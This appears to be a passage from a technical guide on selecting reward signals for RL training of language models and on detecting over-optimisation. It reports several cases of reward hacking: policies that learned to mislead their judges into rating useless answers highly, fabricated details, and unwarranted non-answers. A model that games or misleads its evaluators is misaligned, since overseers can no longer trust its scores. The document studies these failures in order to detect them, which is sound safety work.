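The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but only one of them produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. The 14B judges had higher agreement than either 4B judge and still led to over-optimisation. Policies trained with the 14B judges earned almost the maximum reward from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed.

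The high scores in the table didn't indicate success either. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the highly rated policies and found that the policy consistently failed to do what users had asked. It had learned to write text that misled the judge into accepting useless answers as correct. Rewording gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn about this tactic didn't solve the problem.

This policy also received inflated scores from an outside evaluator, GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers, the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. The prompts and the judging method also differed from those used in training.

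A smaller experiment used judges that compare two outputs, so its agreement figures are the most comparable to the agreement rate. An 8B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of pairs, and one with reasoning agreed on 94.8%. Training on the judge without reasoning again led to over-optimisation. Training on the judge with reasoning produced another policy that misled its judges, and this one scored nearly as well as OpenAI's o3 on Arena-Hard.

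The agreement tests couldn't have revealed this because they used ordinary answers from other models. The tactic emerged only after long training, and in the main experiment gpt-oss-120b's scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before rising quickly. Shorter runs like those of Plesner and colleagues may have ended before anything similar could develop.

Agreement was somewhat informative within a single family of judges. When the researchers varied how long the 8B judge reasoned, its agreement rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies generally improved in the same order. But the highest scores came from misleading text, so an improved score didn't mean the policy was better.

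### Screening and ranking

These studies support using agreement to remove very weak signals. Training on random rewards barely improved the Qwen models or made them worse. LFM2 24B, whose verdicts barely correlated with those of the strong models, was the worst verifier on HealthBench apart from the one that collapsed. An F1 cut-off of 0.70 would have removed three of the twelve verifiers. The 8B models trained with those three had a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.42 for the other nine.

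The cut-off wouldn't have rejected Qwen3 8B, though, and its failure lowers the average for the nine accepted verifiers to 0.39, barely above the 0.37 for the three rejected ones. For the 1.7B model the averages are further apart, at 0.27 and 0.19, so screening seems to help more when the policy is small.

No single threshold will suit every project, because an F1 of 0.70 on medical criteria, an alpha of 70 and agreement on 70% of pairs mean different things, and each depends on how hard the test outputs are to judge. A more useful minimum is for a signal to clearly beat chance and the simple baselines on the same data, as BLEU with five references did.

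Above that minimum, agreement has been a poor guide to which signal is best. Among the eight verifiers that had an F1 of at least 0.70 and didn't collapse, the rank correlation between F1 and the 8B model's score is −0.33. With so few verifiers, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.5, so higher agreement may still help a little. Removing the worst candidates should also weaken the correlation, because the rest differ less in agreement while the noise in each training run stays the same. Differences that agreement doesn't measure, such as the reward variance Razin and colleagues studied, then matter more. ALaRM's runs with each candidate fit this pattern, since GPT-3.5 rated the results from the selected signal and one of the rejected ones about equally.

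A lead of two or three points in agreement is therefore a weak reason to prefer one decent signal to another. The signal with slightly lower agreement may well be the better choice if it needs far fewer resources or makes different errors from the judge.

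## Checks to run before and during training

When two or three signals remain after comparing their agreement with the judge, the checks below can help a team choose among them. The checks that take the least work come first, so a signal that fails an early check never reaches training.

The costs in the table are based on a training run the size of those in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). Each of those runs had 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight samples per prompt, or 307,200 outputs in total. Training also updates the weights, so each training output takes more compute than one generated for a test.

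| Check | What it can detect | Outputs to generate | Result that should change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited answers | a signal that misses lower quality or reacts to harmless rewording | about 400 edited texts | the score often fails to fall with quality, or moves as much after a rewording |
| Spread over samples | scores too close together to train on | 2,400, or none if the next check's samples exist | many groups tie, or the gaps are no larger than the noise |
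| Best-of-n selection | faults among the top-scoring outputs | 19,500, shared by all candidates | the outside evaluator's score falls as n grows |
| Pilot run of 150 steps | faults that appear once the weights change | 76,800 per candidate | the outside score falls, or non-answers or length jump |
| Tests at each checkpoint | over-optimisation in the full run | 600 per checkpoint | reward rises but the outside score doesn't |

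### Edit the answers and score them again

Ryan and colleagues check the AutoMetrics scores with two kinds of edit. A language model proposes ways to make the answers in a dataset worse and then applies them. Harmless edits, such as synonyms, reordering and rephrasing, come from a fixed list. With s as an answer's original score, the two measures are

- sensitivity = the share of answers whose worsened version scores below s
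- stability = 1 − the average of |s − s′|, where s′ is the score of the harmlessly edited version

Here is an invented example with five answers and scores between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Original | Worsened | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The score fell for four of the five worsened answers, so sensitivity is 80%. Rewording moved the scores by 0.036 on average, so stability is 0.964.

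Stability is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score in the table by ten would raise stability to 0.996 without improving the signal, and a signal that gives every answer the same score has perfect stability. It helps to compare the average drop after worsening with the average shift after rewording, because their ratio doesn't change with the scale. Here the drop is 0.156, more than four times the shift.

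AutoMetrics' sensitivity ranged from 81.0% to 97.8% across datasets, compared with 50% for random scores. A team should treat such figures as a minimum requirement, because a language model asked to spoil an answer tends to do so in obvious ways.

Edits aimed at a particular fault are more informative. Wang and colleagues built one reward model from Qwen and another from Llama, both with 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. They also wrote 300 questions about studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. A team could have seen the Qwen reward model's fault before training, because on the starting policies' answers it scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. Policies trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95%.

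The Llama reward model had the same accuracy as the other reward model but a different fault, which the same questions did not reveal before training. It scored invented and honest answers from the starting Qwen policy equally. After training, it scored deflection higher, and the policy left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10%. This habit was nearly the opposite of the one produced by training with the other reward model.

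### Pick the best of n

Best-of-n selection imitates training without changing any weights. The policy generates a pool of outputs for each prompt, the candidate signal scores them, and an outside evaluator judges the highest-scoring of n. As n grows, the selected outputs score higher on the signal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that selection, like training with a penalty on drift, increases any behaviour that is over-represented among the highest-scoring outputs. Gao and colleagues found a similar relation between proxy reward and gold reward under both methods.

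One pool of N outputs gives the result for every n up to N. If k is an output's rank from the bottom under the candidate signal, its chance of being the pick from n random members of the pool is

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a signal ranks four outputs from worst to best, and the outside evaluator gives them 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4 in that order. The expected quality of the pick is 0.50 for n = 1, 0.57 for n = 2, 0.50 for n = 3 and 0.40 for n = 4. Light selection helps, but heavier selection finds the output that the signal overrates.

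This calculation needs an outside score for every output. A version that needs fewer scores sends the evaluator only the outputs that each candidate reward signal picks from the first 4, 16 and 64 samples for each prompt. With 300 prompts and three candidate signals, that takes at most 2,700 comparisons against a separate random sample.

The evaluator is essential because a signal's own scores always rise with n. In one test, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models on 1,000 prompts with n up to 405. One reward model gave its own picks the highest scores of the three, but those picks had the lowest gold scores.

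Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Whether or Where?* how much this test depends on the highest-scoring outputs. At n = 64, about half of the picks come from the top 1% of scores, which hardly affect an agreement rate. In one of their simulations, a signal ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly and still made worse picks as n grew. Finding rare faults requires a large n. If a signal is wrong only about its top 0.1% of outputs, the fault affects 6% of picks at n = 64 and 23% at n = 256. A rising curve therefore does not show that picks would keep improving with a larger pool than the one tested.

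Such declines were rare with real reward models. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and found declines only in code generation. Their measure of errors at the top and ordinary ranking accuracy were about equally good at predicting where limiting n would help. The test can also catch a mistake in set-up. In a separate experiment, a reward model scored mathematics answers without the questions. Its picks were most accurate at n = 4, and their accuracy had dropped 6 points by n = 256. With the questions included, there was no statistically clear decline.

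Passing a best-of-n check is weaker evidence than failing one, because training can move a policy much further than selection can. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 4.5 for n = 256. Wang and colleagues followed their training runs to a divergence of 64, and selection would need an n of at least 10²⁸ to get that far. One of their policies learned to earn extra reward through formatting, but best-of-256 selection with the same reward model showed no sign of it.

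*RewardBench 2* found a similar gap. Its accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 selection results across 113 reward models, but they were a poor guide to PPO results. A rising curve only justifies a pilot run, though a falling one is a good reason to reject a signal.

The same pool shows whether the candidate's scores vary enough to train on. The team divides the samples into groups of the size that training will use and counts the groups in which every score is equal. If the signal is itself a language model, scoring some outputs twice shows how much of the spread is noise. A signal that gives equal scores throughout a third of the groups may still be useful as part of a combined reward, but if the differences between its scores are mostly noise, it needs repeated scoring or a finer scale.

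### Run short pilots

A team can run a pilot with each of two or three finalist reward signals, using the same prompts, settings and evaluator. Some faults appear almost at once. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with GRPO and tested it on 84 held-out questions early in the 476-step run.

| Step | Training reward | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
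| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Accuracy fell by a third in the first tenth of the run. By the end, the model's answers had more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average, and its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 points lower than before training. A 50-step pilot would have prevented most of the wasted training.

Other faults take much longer to appear. When Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen policy on the Qwen reward model, only 7% of the gain in proxy reward at step 50 had no matching gain in gold reward, but by step 600 the share was 39%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policies that misled their judges took at least 700 steps to do so. Pilots are therefore more useful for rejecting a finalist than for ranking two that both improve, especially when each is run with only one random seed.

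### Watch the full run

At each checkpoint, the policy generates two new samples for each of about 300 held-out prompts. The team measures how often the signal agrees with the original judge on these pairs, and preferably with the outside evaluator too. If agreement approaches 50%, the signal no longer separates the policy's better outputs from its worse ones. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is over 5 points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points could be noise.

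Pairs of high-scoring outputs should have a separate row. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which tested policies on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps, points out that average rewards hide disagreements at the high end.

Three other measures cost almost nothing:

- **Length.** Answers from the Qwen policy trained on the Llama reward model grew from 218 tokens to 847. A jump like that is a reason to read the outputs, but penalising length may not help. In a separate test with the Qwen reward model, a length penalty cut answers to 152 tokens and lowered the policy's win rate over its starting version from 66.6% to 60.4%.
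- **Non-answers.** The policies that stopped answering questions usually explained how to look up the answer, so a search for phrases like "I can't" would have missed most cases. A language model can label a sample of answers instead.
- **Diversity.** The share of near-identical outputs to different prompts would have exposed the hotel review that BLEURT rewarded.

A stopping rule that waits for a clear fall in the gold reward can fail, because an exploit can raise the proxy while quality stays the same, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. This happened in one of Wang and colleagues' runs, where the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then levelled off, so such a rule would never have stopped the run.

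A practical rule is to stop when the reward has risen over three checkpoints in a row without the outside score beating its earlier best, then return to the checkpoint with the best outside score. Three checkpoints is a compromise between wasting compute and stopping because of noise. The outside evaluator can be misled too, so people should read some outputs before the team accepts a sudden improvement.

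A team that puts the outside evaluator's score into the reward needs other judges to measure the result. Wang and colleagues needed them after using the gold reward in training for a random 20% of outputs, with a penalty for those the proxy had overrated. This raised the win rate from 66.6% to 71.4%.

### Choosing by training results

Agreement with the judge matters less if a team can train a policy on each signal and choose among the signals by comparing the policies. Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about recordings, using BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE in turn as the reward. These five scores measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference. None of the runs used BERTScore, which compares the two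 texts with a neural network, as a reward.

| Reward | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | **44.9** | 68.6 | 53.4 | 64.9 | 68.5 | **94.5** |
| ROUGE-1 | 38.8 | **68.9** | 53.5 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 93.5 |
| ROUGE-2 | 37.8 | 68.6 | **54.2** | 65.3 | 58.9 | 93.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 38.0 | 68.7 | 53.8 | **65.4** | 59.3 | 93.6 |
| METEOR | 37.7 | 67.0 | 51.7 | 62.6 | **70.3** | 94.0 |

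Each of the five rewards produced the best result on its own metric, so any of them could have ranked first if it had also been used as the evaluator. Elmakies and colleagues chose BLEU because it had the highest average over all six columns. BERTScore, the fairest single column, also favours BLEU, but it compares answers with the same references as the other metrics. Each run took up to 24 hours on four H100 GPUs, so the five runs could have used as much as 480 GPU-hours.

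A team can save much of that by not finishing every run. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward as a bandit problem, in which each trial of an option uses some of the budget and reveals a little about the option's value. The algorithm keeps a separate policy for each candidate reward. It repeatedly picks a candidate, trains its policy for about a hundredth of a normal run, measures the policy on the true task and updates its estimates. On simulated robots, this achieved 56% higher task performance at the largest budget than training on each candidate to the end. It also needed up to eight times fewer GPUs to match rewards designed by experts.

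Even giving every candidate a short trial and then only the leader a long run did much better than giving them all full runs. With three candidates, 150-step trials and 600-step runs, that plan would halve the number of training outputs. Early results can be misleading, though, and ORSO worked best with algorithms that kept returning to candidates that started slowly. The plan also requires a known task reward. This is easy to compute when the reward is a simulated robot's speed, but language-model teams usually don't have one. They can use an outside evaluator instead, but then they need a different evaluator to confirm the result.

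*LASeR*, by Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), does not use an outside evaluator. It chooses one of four reward models for each batch, uses that model to label better and worse answers, and trains the policy on those pairs. Its bandit algorithm favours reward models whose labels lead to a low training loss. Average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks was 76.3%, compared with 74.9% for the reward model with the best benchmark score, 74.7% for a random choice per batch and 73.7% for averaging all four. *LASeR* also took about half as long as averaging. But wrong labels can also lead to a low loss if they are easy to learn. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would probably do so, and the method therefore seems safest when every candidate has already passed the earlier checks.

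### One decision from start to finish

In this invented example, a team is training a model to answer customers' questions about household appliances. The holistic judge is a reward model that has no access to the manuals. The outside evaluator is a language model from another family that has access to them, and it matched technicians' verdicts on 83% of 200 test pairs.

The three candidate rewards are specificity, which counts part names, numbers and steps; source support, which is the share of sentences that the manual supports; and text overlap, which is BLEU against a technician's answer. The team measures agreement on 1,000 pairs of samples and runs best-of-n selection on 300 prompts. Always preferring the longer answer would give 61% agreement on the pairs.

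| | Specificity | Source support | Text overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the judge** | **71%** | **67%** | **66%** |
| Score falls when a false detail is added | 6% | 93% | 81% |
| Score falls when a necessary step is removed | 84% | 35% | 77% |
| Groups of eight with equal scores | 1% | 18% | 0% |
| Outside win rate over a random sample, n = 4 | 58% | 56% | 55% |
| Outside win rate, n = 16 | 55% | 60% | 57% |
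| Outside win rate, n = 64 | 46% | 62% | 59% |

Specificity's lead over source support in agreement with the judge is statistically significant. The two signals differ on 280 pairs, and the judge agrees with specificity on 160 of them (McNemar statistic 5.7). The team still rejects specificity because it rewards details whether or not they are true. The edits reveal this fault, and best-of-n selection shows that the policy already produces enough false details for it to matter. Among 50 answers picked at n = 64, technicians find 19 with a detail that the manual doesn't support, compared with 6 among 50 random samples. The judge had missed this problem because it couldn't check the manual either.

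The other two signals each get a 150-step pilot.

| | Start | Source support | Text overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside win rate over the starting model | | 60% | 57% |
| Non-answers | 4% | 16% | 5% |
| Average length in tokens | 140 | 96 | 148 |
| Agreement on fresh pairs | 67% and 66% | 58% | 64% |

The 3-point difference in win rate is well within the margin of error. The non-answers are a bigger concern. The source-support policy gave 48 non-answers to 300 questions, and 37 of those were to questions whose answers were in the manual. There was an early sign of this in the edits, where removing a necessary step seldom lowered the source-support score. The team chooses text overlap, which had the lowest agreement of the three.

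The team continues that pilot as the full run and tests the policy every 50 steps. The outside win rate reaches 66% at step 350. Over the next three checkpoints the reward keeps rising, but the win rate is 64%, 66% and 65%, so the team stops at step 500 and keeps the checkpoint from step 350. Technicians then compare that model with the starting one on 500 new prompts and prefer the trained model on 62% of them, give or take 4 points. The whole process generates about 360,000 outputs, or 39% of the number needed for three full training runs.
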